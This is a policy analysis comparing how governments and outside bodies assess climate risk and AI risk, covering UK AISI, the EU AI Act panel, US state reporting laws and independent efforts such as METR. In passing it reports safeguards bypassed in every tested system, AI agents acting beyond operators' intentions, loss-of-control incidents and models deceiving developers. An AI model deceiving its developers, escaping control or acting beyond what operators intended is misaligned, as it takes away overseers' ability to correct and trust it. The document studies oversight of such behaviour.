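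The report combines tests of more than 30 models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists its subjects as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. Two of the findings in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* show the kind of evidence it offers:

- Models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The length of the cyber tasks they could finish unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.
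- Testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined. However, finding one that would help with biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time for one model as for another released six months earlier.

The eight-month estimate soon went out of date. In September 2026 the AI minister told Parliament about newer UK AISI results, published in May (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). They showed a doubling every five months since late 2024, and the most recent models were well above even that trend. A five-year cycle like the one for climate would be far too slow for AI, and even a yearly report would need updates between editions.

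The trends report is narrower than a national risk assessment. It mainly measures what models can do and how well their safeguards work. To judge the risk to the country, the government would also need to estimate who might misuse the models and how well hospitals, banks and power companies could cope. The report also relies on UK AISI's own tests, while the US National Climate Assessment reviews published research. Outsiders would find many of UK AISI's tests hard to repeat because they don't have the same access to the models.

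UK AISI and the government called the report "first" and "inaugural", which implies a series. No second edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, just under a year after the first.

### Who decides what UK AISI publishes

No Act of Parliament created the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), so it has no statutory duty to publish another edition or to meet a publication date, and outside experts have no statutory right to review the text. AISI describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to ministers. The government does not seem to have published a rule on who must approve the institute's reports.

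The clearest example of a publication decision came on 30 November 2026, the day after UK AISI's directors wrote a four-page letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. He asked the institute to publish it, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the directors' view that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". They also believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

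Burnham was about to propose an international agreement on AI safety, so the letter helped his case. A prime minister with other plans could have left it unpublished, and the public might never have known it existed.

There is no public evidence that British ministers have suppressed a UK AISI finding, and the institute has published some findings that were awkward. In summer 2026, AI agents it was testing did things their operators had not intended. Narayan told Parliament that UK AISI stopped the work, investigated and published the results. It did so under a government that wanted to be seen taking AI risk seriously, so its openness has not yet been tested under a government less receptive to its findings.

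Ministers can also change what UK AISI studies. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding paper for the institute, states that "both AI safety and security are in scope". In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, without needing a vote in Parliament. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

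Narayan was not yet a minister at the time, so the reasons he gave in February 2026 were second-hand. He told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI increasingly affected national security and that ministers wanted the institute to keep this in mind (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He was also sure that the new name had helped the institute recruit certain kinds of specialist.

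These are reasonable grounds, and a body with limited staff has to choose its subjects. UK AISI also still looks beyond security in the narrow sense under its new name, since its trends report covers AI's influence on people. But ministers moved attention away from a contested subject as easily as the Trump administration did when it told NIST to revise its AI risk framework. A statute that listed required subjects, as the US climate law does, would have made that shift harder.

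| | Climate risk | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to report | Climate Change Act 2008 | None |
| Interval | Five years, unless the minister publishes reasons for a delay | None set |
| Independent advice | The Climate Change Committee must publish it | None required |
| Government response | Adaptation programme | None required |
| Who can end the reports | Parliament | Ministers |

### AI in the National Risk Register

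The government also covers AI in the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment of emergencies that could strike the country. The 2023 edition treats AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually does damage, and gives misinformation as an example. It scores sudden emergencies such as pandemics and floods for likelihood and impact, but does not score AI. The government later moved chronic risks to a separate publication, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025.

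Including AI in the National Risk Register gives it a place in national planning, but a few paragraphs there can't replace a full assessment. The Cabinet Office publishes the register as a matter of policy, so ministers could drop AI from it or stop publishing it.

### The debate over legislation

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the companies developing the most powerful models. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, says the government also promised to make UK AISI a statutory body. Neither seems to have happened by December 2026.

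Narayan's update of 7 September 2026 followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI reported incidents with AI agents. He announced no frontier AI bill, but he listed £115 million for work on biological risks and for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and a bill on cyber security for essential services. He argued that existing security practices would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, which is a fair reason for not rushing a new law. But he warned that AI could advance faster than the means of controlling it.

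A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses and several parties, called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single AI regulator with enforcement powers (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The committee found that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones, and that developers deal with UK AISI only voluntarily.

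Parliament's main report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concentrates on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. In 2025, ministers told UK AISI not to focus on a subject closely related to discrimination, so its tests may provide little evidence on one of Parliament's main concerns.

Not everyone agreed that the law needed such a large change. The data protection regulator told the committee that the problems AI poses for privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that a frontier AI bill makes sense only if the government also gives existing regulators more money and fills gaps in their powers.

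The government had two months to respond to the committee's 20 recommendations (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026). By then, ministers were less firmly opposed to a new law. Narayan told another parliamentary committee on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and in October the government said it was examining stronger legal protections (WAM, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Burnham's announcement of 30 November included a new Cabinet committee on AI and plans for international standards, but no frontier AI bill.

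### Whether UK AISI should have a statute

Narayan's main argument against a statute is that UK AISI already has better access to unreleased models than any similar body. He told the human rights committee in February that he saw no reason to think a new legal form would improve that access, though he would keep the question under review. Companies might also share less with a regulator that could fine them than with researchers who want to help fix a problem.

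Supporters can add that AI changes quickly and statutes are slow to amend. The US climate law, for example, still has a clause reflecting the science of 1990. Ministers set up UK AISI within months in 2023 and have since given it new work without waiting for Parliament.

The argument about access weakened in September 2026. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. UK AISI confirmed that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October, Narayan said that Britain had kept its access to the most powerful models after weeks of talks with the US government and the companies. He said UK AISI was testing one of those models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

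A British statute might not have prevented this, because Parliament has little power over an unreleased model on an American company's computers. Parliament could require testing before a model is sold in Britain, but a company might then release the model elsewhere first. The case for a statute to secure access is therefore weaker than its supporters suggest.

A duty to report would bind ministers, not companies. Parliament could adapt the Climate Change Act to AI by requiring more frequent risk assessments, published reasons for any delay, and advice from an independent committee. UK AISI could stay as it is and supply much of the evidence. The Act also has a model for protecting secrets. When public bodies and utilities report on their own climate risks, ministers may leave out anything they could withhold under freedom of information law.

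Companies might still be less open with UK AISI if they knew that a public report would follow. The evidence so far doesn't suggest a serious problem, since Narayan described the institute's access as unmatched two months after it published results from more than 30 models. But the institute chose to publish those results, and companies might react differently if it were legally required to publish.

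The human rights committee's main proposals would regulate the companies that build and use AI. Parliament could pass a bill based on them without requiring ministers to publish any assessment of the risks AI poses to the country.

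## Laws in the EU and US states that require reports on AI risk

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have laws that require reports on AI risk, but most of the duties fall on companies. None of the four laws requires a public body to assess the overall risk from AI the way the 1990 Act does for climate change.

### Disclosure, audits and public assessment

The laws contain duties of two kinds, disclosure and audit, which people can easily mistake for public assessment:

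- Disclosure: a company describes the risks of its own models and what it does about them. Under California's SB 53, passed in 2025, large developers must publish a safety framework. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to the California Legislature's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*.
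- Audit: an outsider checks whether the company has done what the law requires.
- Public assessment: a public body collects evidence from many sources, judges how serious the risk is to the population and reports its findings.

Only a public assessment resembles the National Climate Assessment. Every company can disclose what the law requires without anyone being responsible for combining the results. For example, each company might accurately report that its own model adds little to the risk of cyberattacks, but none would have to work out what happens when attackers can use all the models.

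The company publishes its framework itself, so a governor or president who dislikes the contents cannot hold it back, as they could with a government report. But the company has its own reasons to play down the danger.

An audit can correct some of that bias. Illinois, which passed SB 315 in 2026, is the only one of the three states to require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year, and the law sets rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report and keep the original for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But the auditor checks compliance with SB 315, so a company with a modest safety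 framework might pass by following it, even if its models were dangerous.

An earlier draft of California's law also included annual audits, according to the California Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 53*. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the small AI-auditing industry time to grow, but lawmakers dropped them from the final version.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU has the strongest protection for independent experts. Article 68 of its AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the European Commission to set up a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models such as those behind chatbots. The panel's members must be independent of AI companies and may "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone".

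The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets the Commission dismiss a member of the scientific panel who resigns, loses their independence or breaks the confidentiality rules, and requires it to appoint a replacement. It does not list disagreement with the Commission as a ground for dismissal. The experts writing the sixth US climate assessment had no such protection when the Trump administration released them all by email.

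The Commission still has other ways to influence the panel. It chooses the members and appoints them for only two years, so it could decline to renew a member it found troublesome. It also appoints the chair, after the members recommend someone. The AI Office helps run the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure.

Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that the model meets the Act's test for systemic risk. The process works like this:

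1. Members can start work on an alert on their own initiative.
2. If they need information from the developer, the member leading the work can ask for it with the support of a third of the panel. The AI Office can refuse the request.
3. At least half the panel plus one, which means 31 of the present 60 members, must approve the alert. It has to include the facts and the panel's reasons.
4. The AI Office may then demand documents, test the model or ask the developer to restrict it, but it does not have to do anything.

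Developers who refuse the Commission's demands face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The American and British testing bodies depend on companies' consent, so the EU has much stronger legal power to get the evidence. However, the panel can use that power only through the AI Office, and each alert covers one model.

The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations without undue delay. It can withhold them to protect business secrets or the "strategic interests of the Union", an exception that officials could interpret broadly. The regulation does not make clear whether an alert counts as an opinion, so the AI Office might receive an alert and neither act on it nor publish it.

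The panel could perhaps write a broader assessment anyway, because its duty to advise the AI Office is wide and members may start other tasks without being asked. But the Commission pays them only for work the AI Office requests, so they would be unpaid, like most of the people who wrote the climate assessment.

The European Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models, and about AI systems that improve themselves (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). It does not seem to have published an alert or opinion by December 2026, but this is weak evidence of any problem because the panel was only six months old.

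### The Commission's own reports

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to report on several subjects at fixed intervals:

| Subject | Deadline | Must the report be public? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices | Every year | No |
| New categories of high-risk use, transparency rules and supervision | 2 August 2028, then every four years | No |
| Powers and resources of the AI Office | 2 August 2028 | No |
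| Standards for energy-efficient AI models | 2 August 2028, then every four years | Yes |
| The Act as a whole | 2 August 2029, then every four years | Yes |
| Enforcement | 2 August 2031 | No |

These reports mainly evaluate the law. The yearly review comes closest to a risk assessment, because the Commission can hardly decide whether to ban a practice without considering its harm. The AI Office must also develop an "objective and participative methodology" for evaluating risk levels, to guide these reviews. But the Commission could meet the yearly duty with a short statement that the lists need no changes. And because the lists cover uses of AI, such as software that selects job applicants, reviewing them is a poor way to examine whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a weapon.

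The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so the Commission had to send two sets of yearly findings to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, by August 2026. Article 112 doesn't give the public a right to see these findings. The Global Change Research Act doesn't give the public a right to see the assessments it requires either.

The Omnibus, a July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, did not change Articles 68, 90 or 112. Its official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, promises the AI Office "adequate resources" and requires it to publish certain enforcement decisions about particular AI systems, including the companies' names. Readers will learn more about individual cases, but no one is required to draw general conclusions from them.

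The Omnibus also weakened the first reports indirectly. Lawmakers postponed most rules on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products, but kept the reporting dates. The Commission will therefore have to evaluate supervision after eight months of experience with the rules for those uses and none with the rules for those products.

### Yearly reports by California, New York and Illinois

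The three states each require an agency to write a yearly report. They are much closer to accident statistics than to a climate assessment.

California's duties start first. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the Office of Emergency Services must begin issuing yearly reports on critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, without identifying the companies involved. By the same date, the attorney general must start publishing summaries of whistleblower reports, and the Department of Technology must begin a yearly review of which models and developers the law should cover. This review could keep the law up to date as AI changes. The US climate statute has no procedure for such updates.

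New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that will collect incident reports and can write detailed rules. The office must also publish yearly reports on AI safety from 2028, according to an encyclopedia article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

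Illinois has the widest reporting duty of the three. Its emergency management agency, in consultation with the attorney general, must summarise the incidents it has reviewed and recommend updates to SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the report must cover "any other relevant developments". Depending on its ambition, the agency could use those words to justify a general assessment of AI risk or address them in a single paragraph.

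The reports' main limitation is what counts as an incident. New York's definition includes the occurrence of a catastrophic risk, and the theft or loss of control of a model if either leads to death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A model that escaped control without hurting or deceiving anyone might not count, so the state could report no incidents for a year with several near misses. Unlike the National Climate Assessment, none of these reports has to cover anything beyond the past year.

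Secrecy also reduces what readers can learn. California exempts the original incident reports from its public records law, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Illinois must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These exceptions are fair in principle, but only a few companies are large enough to report much, so readers may guess which one an anonymous incident involved. Officials may respond by giving very little detail.

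The states' figures will also be hard to add up. One company may have to report the same incident to California within 15 days and to New York and Illinois within 72 hours. Anonymous totals would not show whether the states had counted the same incident more than once.

### The duties compared

| | EU scientific panel | European Commission | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
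| Author | Up to 60 independent experts | Commission staff | Emergency office; attorney general for whistleblower reports | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency, consulting the attorney general |
| Deadline | None | Yearly, 2028, 2029 and 2031 | Yearly from January 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly |
| Recipient | AI Office | Parliament and Council | Legislature and governor | Public | State government |
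| Required content | Suspected risk of one model; technical advice | How well the Act works and whether to extend it | Incidents and whistleblower reports | AI safety | Incidents, suggested changes to the law, other developments |
| Publication | Opinions, unless secret | Two of the reports | Anonymous summaries | Yearly report | Anonymous summary without sensitive details |
| Protection of authors | No instructions; limited grounds for dismissal | None specific to these reports | Attorney general is elected separately from the governor | Office answers to the governor | Agency answers to the governor, but consults an elected attorney general |
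| Enforcement if no report appears | None | Parliament, Council or a member state can sue | State courts | State courts, untested | State courts, untested |
| Position in December 2026 | No published alert or opinion | Yearly findings already due; the rest due from 2028 | First report due in January | Not yet due | None published; companies start filing in January |

The fines in the state laws apply to companies, so they do not push an agency to publish its own report on time. In Illinois, for example, a developer can owe $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can bring the case.

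Someone would have to sue the agency, as environmental groups did over the overdue climate assessment. This may be easier in California courts than in federal courts, because California judges often let citizens enforce a public duty without showing that the failure to perform it harmed them personally.

The judge in that case did not let individual members of Congress join it. In the EU, the European Parliament, the Council or any member state can sue the Commission for failing to act. Sweden did so after the Commission missed a December 2013 deadline for criteria on hormone-disrupting chemicals, and won in 2015. A court could similarly find that the Commission had failed to submit a report on the AI Act, but the ruling would not guarantee the quality of the report.

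### Federal pre-emption

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that sought "to wrest control of AI regulation away from the states", in the words of PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act just over a week later.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Trump's order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, where it would have to persuade a judge that the laws conflict with the Constitution or an existing federal law. Congress could override state AI laws directly, and the 2026 House proposals would do so to varying degrees.

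A broad federal law would affect the three kinds of duty differently. It could end both Illinois's mandatory audits and companies' disclosures to the states. The voluntary White House Accord would be a poor replacement for the audits.

The states would probably still be legally required to produce their own reports. The Supreme Court has held that Congress may override state rules for private companies but may not direct state officials in their own work. California's emergency office could therefore still have to report every year, but companies would no longer have to tell it about incidents, so it might have to rely on news coverage and tips from the public.

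Federal reporting could work better than state reporting. A company would file once, by one deadline, and a federal agency could count each incident once, compare it with classified intelligence and see patterns that a single state might miss. But these benefits depend on Congress requiring a federal agency to collect the reports and publish an analysis. If Congress only overrides the state laws, the country will have less information about AI risk than it has now.

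New York and Illinois have already allowed for a compromise. New York's new office can let companies report incidents under federal rules it approves instead, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Illinois can do the same for incident reports, risk mitigation and audits if the federal requirements are at least roughly as strict. Companies would avoid duplicate work, but without copies of the federal filings, the states would have little to put in their yearly reports.

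California's reporting duty begins on 1 January 2027, two days before House Republicans' target date for their AI bill. If the bill pre-empted state disclosure laws, Congress would cut off the information for these reports before anyone could judge whether the reports were useful.

Congress cannot override the EU AI Act, which applies to American companies that offer their models in the EU. The AI Office could still demand their documents and test their models, but it would not have to share its findings with the American public.

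## Assessments continued outside government

On 30 June 2025 the Trump administration took down the website that hosted every edition of the National Climate Assessment. Within three weeks, scientists had found or made copies of all five editions. Continuing the assessment outside government has been much slower, and the scientists leading the main effort say their work does not replace the official report. Outside experts already write the broadest available report on AI risk, but companies and governments can withhold much of the evidence these experts need.

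### The removal of the website

The site belonged to the USGCRP. Visitors found no explanation and no link to another source, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *National Climate Assessments Removed from Federal Websites*. A NASA spokesperson confirmed the site's closure to reporters (ABC News, *Trump administration shutters major federal climate website*, 2025). The White House first responded that NASA would house the information to comply with the law (Borenstein, *Major climate change reports are removed from U.S. websites*, 2025).

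On 3 July NASA promised to host "all preexisting reports", but it dropped the plan on 14 July. According to Michigan Public's *The Trump administration reverses its promise to publish key climate reports online* (2025), NASA's press secretary said the USGCRP had met its legal duty "by presenting its reports to Congress" and that NASA had no obligation to host them.

NASA was right about the 1990 Act, which does not impose the duty to publish that the White House had claimed. NASA could therefore withdraw its promise without breaking the law. John Holdren, Obama's former science adviser, accused the administration of offering a consolation to calm the initial outrage and then taking it away. No public evidence shows whether officials planned this.

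Energy Secretary Chris Wright later gave a different account, saying that the administration was changing the published assessments before putting them back online (Nilsen and Freedman, 2025, *Scientists launch coordinated response to Trump’s attempt to wipe credible climate research*). If he was right, officials removed the reports before they had decided what was wrong with them. The formal proposal to amend NCA5 came a year later and covered only that edition.

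The administration had closed the main point of access to the assessments but had not deleted every copy. NOAA still had copies in its library, and in September 2026 Pacenza and colleagues could still link to the full text of NCA5 on the federal Climate Resilience Toolkit, a website for local planners. Nilsen and Freedman therefore slightly overstated the removal when they wrote that the administration had taken all the assessments off federal websites.

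That was still a serious loss for people who don't search library catalogues. Holdren told Borenstein that governors and mayors had used the 2014 edition to decide whether to raise roads, build seawalls or move hospital generators out of basements. A library PDF also cannot reproduce NCA5's interactive atlas, which showed projections for individual counties.

### The copies and what made them possible

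On 21 July 2025 RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, published *National Climate Assessment links* (2025), a list of surviving copies of the assessments. It links to the first two editions through the Internet Archive and to most of the later ones through NOAA's library. The bloggers also saved PDFs of all five editions on their own site. The NCA5 atlas was still available from Esri, the mapping company that hosted it. The University of North Texas has an archived copy of the website that USGCRP built for the 2014 edition.

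The most complete replacement for the NCA5 website is a clone made by Climate.us, as the group explains in *Climate experts respond to the government’s plan* (2026). Laid-off staff of climate.gov, NOAA's public information site, started Climate.us after the administration redirected climate.gov's visitors elsewhere, according to UA.News' *Dismissed scientists in the US publish climate change report*. The clone is more useful than a PDF because the official version of NCA5 was a website.

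Other groups record the deletions. The National Security Archive's *Disappearing Data Part II* (2025) includes screenshots of federal climate pages before and after officials changed them. The screenshots are good evidence of what officials removed, but a city engineer can't use them in place of the National Climate Assessment.

Three decisions that the USGCRP and the authors made before publication helped the people who made these copies:

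- Rights: US copyright does not cover work that federal employees write as part of their jobs, as the notice on a paper by Crimmins and colleagues states. Many NCA5 authors worked outside government, however, and they gave up their rights to the text. Otherwise Climate.us might have needed permission from hundreds of people.
- Data: the USGCRP published the data behind the figures. The authors also used only sources that met federal documentation standards, according to PreventionWeb's *Fifth national climate assessment*. Someone reading a copy can therefore trace a finding to research that the government does not control.
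- References: NCA5 and its chapters have digital object identifiers (DOIs), the permanent codes that researchers cite in place of web addresses. A DOI leads to whatever address its owner has registered, so it can fail when the owner takes a page down. But it still tells readers which document an earlier study cited.

The 1990 Act requires none of these. An administration would also find it hard to alter the text unnoticed with several independent copies in circulation, because anyone could compare them. But Climate.us has no authority to issue official corrections to its copy. If the government adopts its amendment, two versions of NCA5 will circulate, and anyone citing the report will have to specify which one.

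### The advisory committee of 2017

Climate scientists had already tried once to continue federal work on their own. In 2015 NOAA set up the 15-member Advisory Committee for the Sustained National Climate Assessment to suggest how the government could update the assessment continuously and make it more useful to local officials. The committee's charter expired on 20 August 2017, and the Trump administration did not renew it. This was lawful, and NOAA was probably right that ending the committee would not affect the fourth assessment, which federal officials were running.

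In January 2018 New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, announced that the group would reconvene with his state's support. Columbia University and the American Meteorological Society also backed it. Richard Moss remained chair, and the membership grew to about 20. In April 2019 the group published its report in the society's journal *Weather, Climate, and Society*. It recommended that states, cities, universities and professional bodies form a consortium to help local officials apply climate science.

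The group finished its advice, but no federal official had to receive it or respond. The group also had to find new backers, and Cuomo, a Democrat who often attacked Trump's climate policy, had political reasons to help. The group's report covered how to carry out assessments but did not assess the country's climate risks. The consortium it proposed does not seem to have produced a national assessment.

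### How the U.S. Climate Collection works

A larger effort began four days after the sixth edition's authors were dismissed in April 2025, when the American Geophysical Union (AGU) and the American Meteorological Society (AMS) announced a special collection of papers on climate change in the United States. They said the collection "does not replace the NCA" (AGU, 2025), but Freedman (2025), in *Earth science societies take on US climate report*, described it as a set of reports "in its place". Brandon Jones, AGU's president, told him it would be more like a library that grows over time.

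Jones's comparison is accurate because the societies do not appoint a team to cover a fixed list of subjects. Any scientist may propose a paper, and the societies encouraged the dismissed authors to do so, according to CBS News' *After Trump dismisses hundreds of scientists working on climate report*. Five researchers organise the project, now called the U.S. Climate Collection. One of them is Robert Kopp, the dismissed author who later commented on the amendment to NCA5.

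The call for papers of 25 September 2025, from AGU (2025), asks for two kinds of work. One is synthesis papers, which combine the results of many earlier studies. The other is research on how to design better assessments. Papers go through these steps:

1. Authors fill in a form and choose up to three journals.
2. The organisers screen the proposal and decide which journal suits it best.
3. They invite selected authors to submit a full paper.
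4. The journal sends the paper to peer reviewers.
5. If the reviewers and editors accept it, the journal publishes it and anyone can read it free of charge.

AGU and AMS's *U.S. Climate Collection* has no closing date for submissions. The journals normally charge authors to publish, but the societies promise to waive or reduce fees for those who have lost jobs or research money. They are also asking for donations.

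Peer review is a useful check on each paper, but it is narrower than the review NCA5 received. Journal reviewers judge individual papers, and nobody is responsible for checking whether the whole collection neglects a region, overstates a danger or leaves out conflicting research. Unlike the USGCRP, journals do not usually invite public comment on drafts.

### The first paper

The first paper, *Research Priorities for Robust Climate Assessments in the United States* (2026), appeared in September 2026, almost 17 months after the societies announced the project. AGU's *Earth's Future* and the *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society* published it at the same time. Many of its authors had been working on the sixth assessment.

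The paper identifies subjects that a future assessment could usefully cover because research on them has advanced since NCA5, as well as gaps that researchers should fill first. Priorities include the indirect costs of climate change to the economy, the risks to farming, and hazards that occur together, such as a heatwave and wildfire smoke.

Idaho Learning News' *Fired by President Trump, 175 Climate Scientists Published the Report Anyway* (2026) gives the number of authors as 175, citing NBC News, and says the paper describes progress on flood risk, sinking coastal land and hurricanes that strengthen quickly. Its headline is misleading because the scientists published a guide to the research needed for such a report, not the report they had been writing. A mayor could not use the guide to find out how much rain the city's drains should handle in 2050.

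Melissa Kenney, one of the lead authors, told Rolling Stone that without regular assessments, people may make decisions "using yesterday's climate information", according to YVE Style's *Former Government Scientists Innovate to Raise Climate Change Awareness*. The Collection could eventually supply newer information, but the societies told CBS News that the full set of papers might take years.

Outside scientists can work much faster when they are responding to an existing text. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University helped organise a rebuttal of the Energy Department's 2025 climate report, and the volunteers who wrote it finished in less than a month, according to CBS News' *More than 85 climate experts say Energy Department report on greenhouse gases*. They could go through the department's 151 pages section by section, whereas scientists writing a national assessment must first decide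 what to cover, then find people who know each subject and region.

### What the Collection lacks

No law requires the societies to continue, so they can stop whenever volunteers or money run out. But the Collection is better protected than the official assessment in one respect, because the president cannot dismiss its organisers. The official assessment's legal mandate did not keep the sixth edition's authors in their posts.

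A shortage of staff may be a bigger problem. NCA5 had support staff and a federal member on every chapter team. The societies have experienced journal editors but cannot order an agency to provide a dataset or assign a scientist to a chapter.

The Collection's regional coverage depends on what researchers choose to submit. NCA5 had a chapter on every region, including Alaska, Hawaii and the Caribbean territories. The Collection may receive ten papers on California and none on the Northern Great Plains. Its organisers could reduce this risk by asking particular teams to write about neglected regions, but the call for papers does not commit them to complete coverage.

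Official standing is the hardest thing for outsiders to replace. Crimmins and colleagues, who worked on the assessment, rank it among the government's most authoritative scientific reports. A state applying for flood-protection money can cite the federal government's own findings, whereas an agency can treat a journal article as one study among many. But official standing does not guarantee quality, and an edition produced under Matthew Wielicki could have more legal standing than the Collection and much weaker support among scientists.

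Other organisations already do part of the work. The American Meteorological Society publishes a yearly report on the global climate, and 625 scientists from 60 countries contributed to the latest edition, according to NCICS's *The State of the Climate in 2025* (2026). The yearly report mainly records what has happened, so it gives planners little guidance about future risks in their area. The National Academies reviewed the evidence on greenhouse gases in 2025 with their own money and finished in about two months. They could probably write a national assessment if somebody paid for it.

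Outside bodies can also face political pressure. Before the National Academies published a July 2026 report on how climate change affects extreme weather, Republican lawmakers wrote to the organisation's president alleging bias and demanding details of the authors' professional ties, according to TAG24's *Major US science body prepares to launch climate change report*. Asking about conflicts of interest is reasonable, particularly when the findings may be used in lawsuits. The National Academies published anyway, because lawmakers had no power to dismiss the authors.

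### The International AI Safety Report

Costa Samaras, another organiser of the Collection, told Rolling Stone that scientists must keep the public informed of risks "in climate, in health, in security or in AI". The International AI Safety Report is the closest anyone has come to doing this for AI. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped pioneer modern AI. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

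More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, which examines evidence on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well developers manage those risks. The risks include deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks, malfunctions, and wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. Like the National Climate Assessment, the report mainly reviews existing research and does not recommend particular policies. But because it covers the whole world, it does not estimate how well American hospitals or power companies, for example, could withstand an attack.

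The report is only partly independent of governments. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of a panel that advises the writers, but the writers decide the content. The secretariat, which organises the work, is mainly in UK AISI, with other staff at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec. The British government funds UK AISI and could withdraw it from the project without a vote in Parliament. Bengio could look for another host, as the climate advisory committee did in 2018, but he might lose time and experienced staff.

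The United States backed the first edition of the International AI Safety Report but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. The experts published it anyway. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, government delegates approve summaries line by line, which gives each government a chance to delay or soften the wording. The AI experts avoided that problem by controlling the text themselves, but no government has accepted their findings in detail, so an American official can easily dismiss them as somebody else's opinion.

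No treaty or statute requires another edition of the International AI Safety Report, so it is easier to stop than an assessment that Congress has ordered. However, no single government can rewrite it.

### What an independent evaluator can learn

Other outsiders produce new evidence instead of reviewing what exists. METR, a non-profit organisation in California, tests how well AI systems complete long tasks on their own. Its staff measure how long skilled people take to do each task, then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. They publish the result as the model's "time horizon". METR has described the method in detail, so other researchers can examine and debate it.

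METR relies on donations and does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies have given it free access to their models. Its funding makes it more independent than a paid consultant, but it has no legal right to test a model before release, and a company can attach conditions to access. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. Some review was reasonable because OpenAI had shared confidential information. The disclosure helped readers judge the report, but they could not see what changes, if any, OpenAI had requested.

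A developer could respond to an evaluator's criticism by choosing a different evaluator next time. Readers need not assume that METR has softened a finding for this reason, but an assessment that depends on developers for access needs a way to reassure them.

### The limits on outside access

A team outside government could read almost everything that the National Climate Assessment's authors read. An outside team assessing AI would have much less of the important evidence:

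| Evidence | Who controls it | What outsiders can use |
|---|---|---|
| Published research and test results | Nobody, once published | All of it |
| Models that anyone can download | Whoever has a copy | The model itself, including with its safeguards removed |
| Models that companies sell as a service | The company | Tests through ordinary accounts, with safeguards on and under the company's terms |
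| Unreleased models | The company | Only what the company permits |
| Records of misuse and accidents | Mainly the company | Published accounts and, from 2027, anonymous state summaries |
| Classified tests | Governments | Unclassified summaries, if officials release them |

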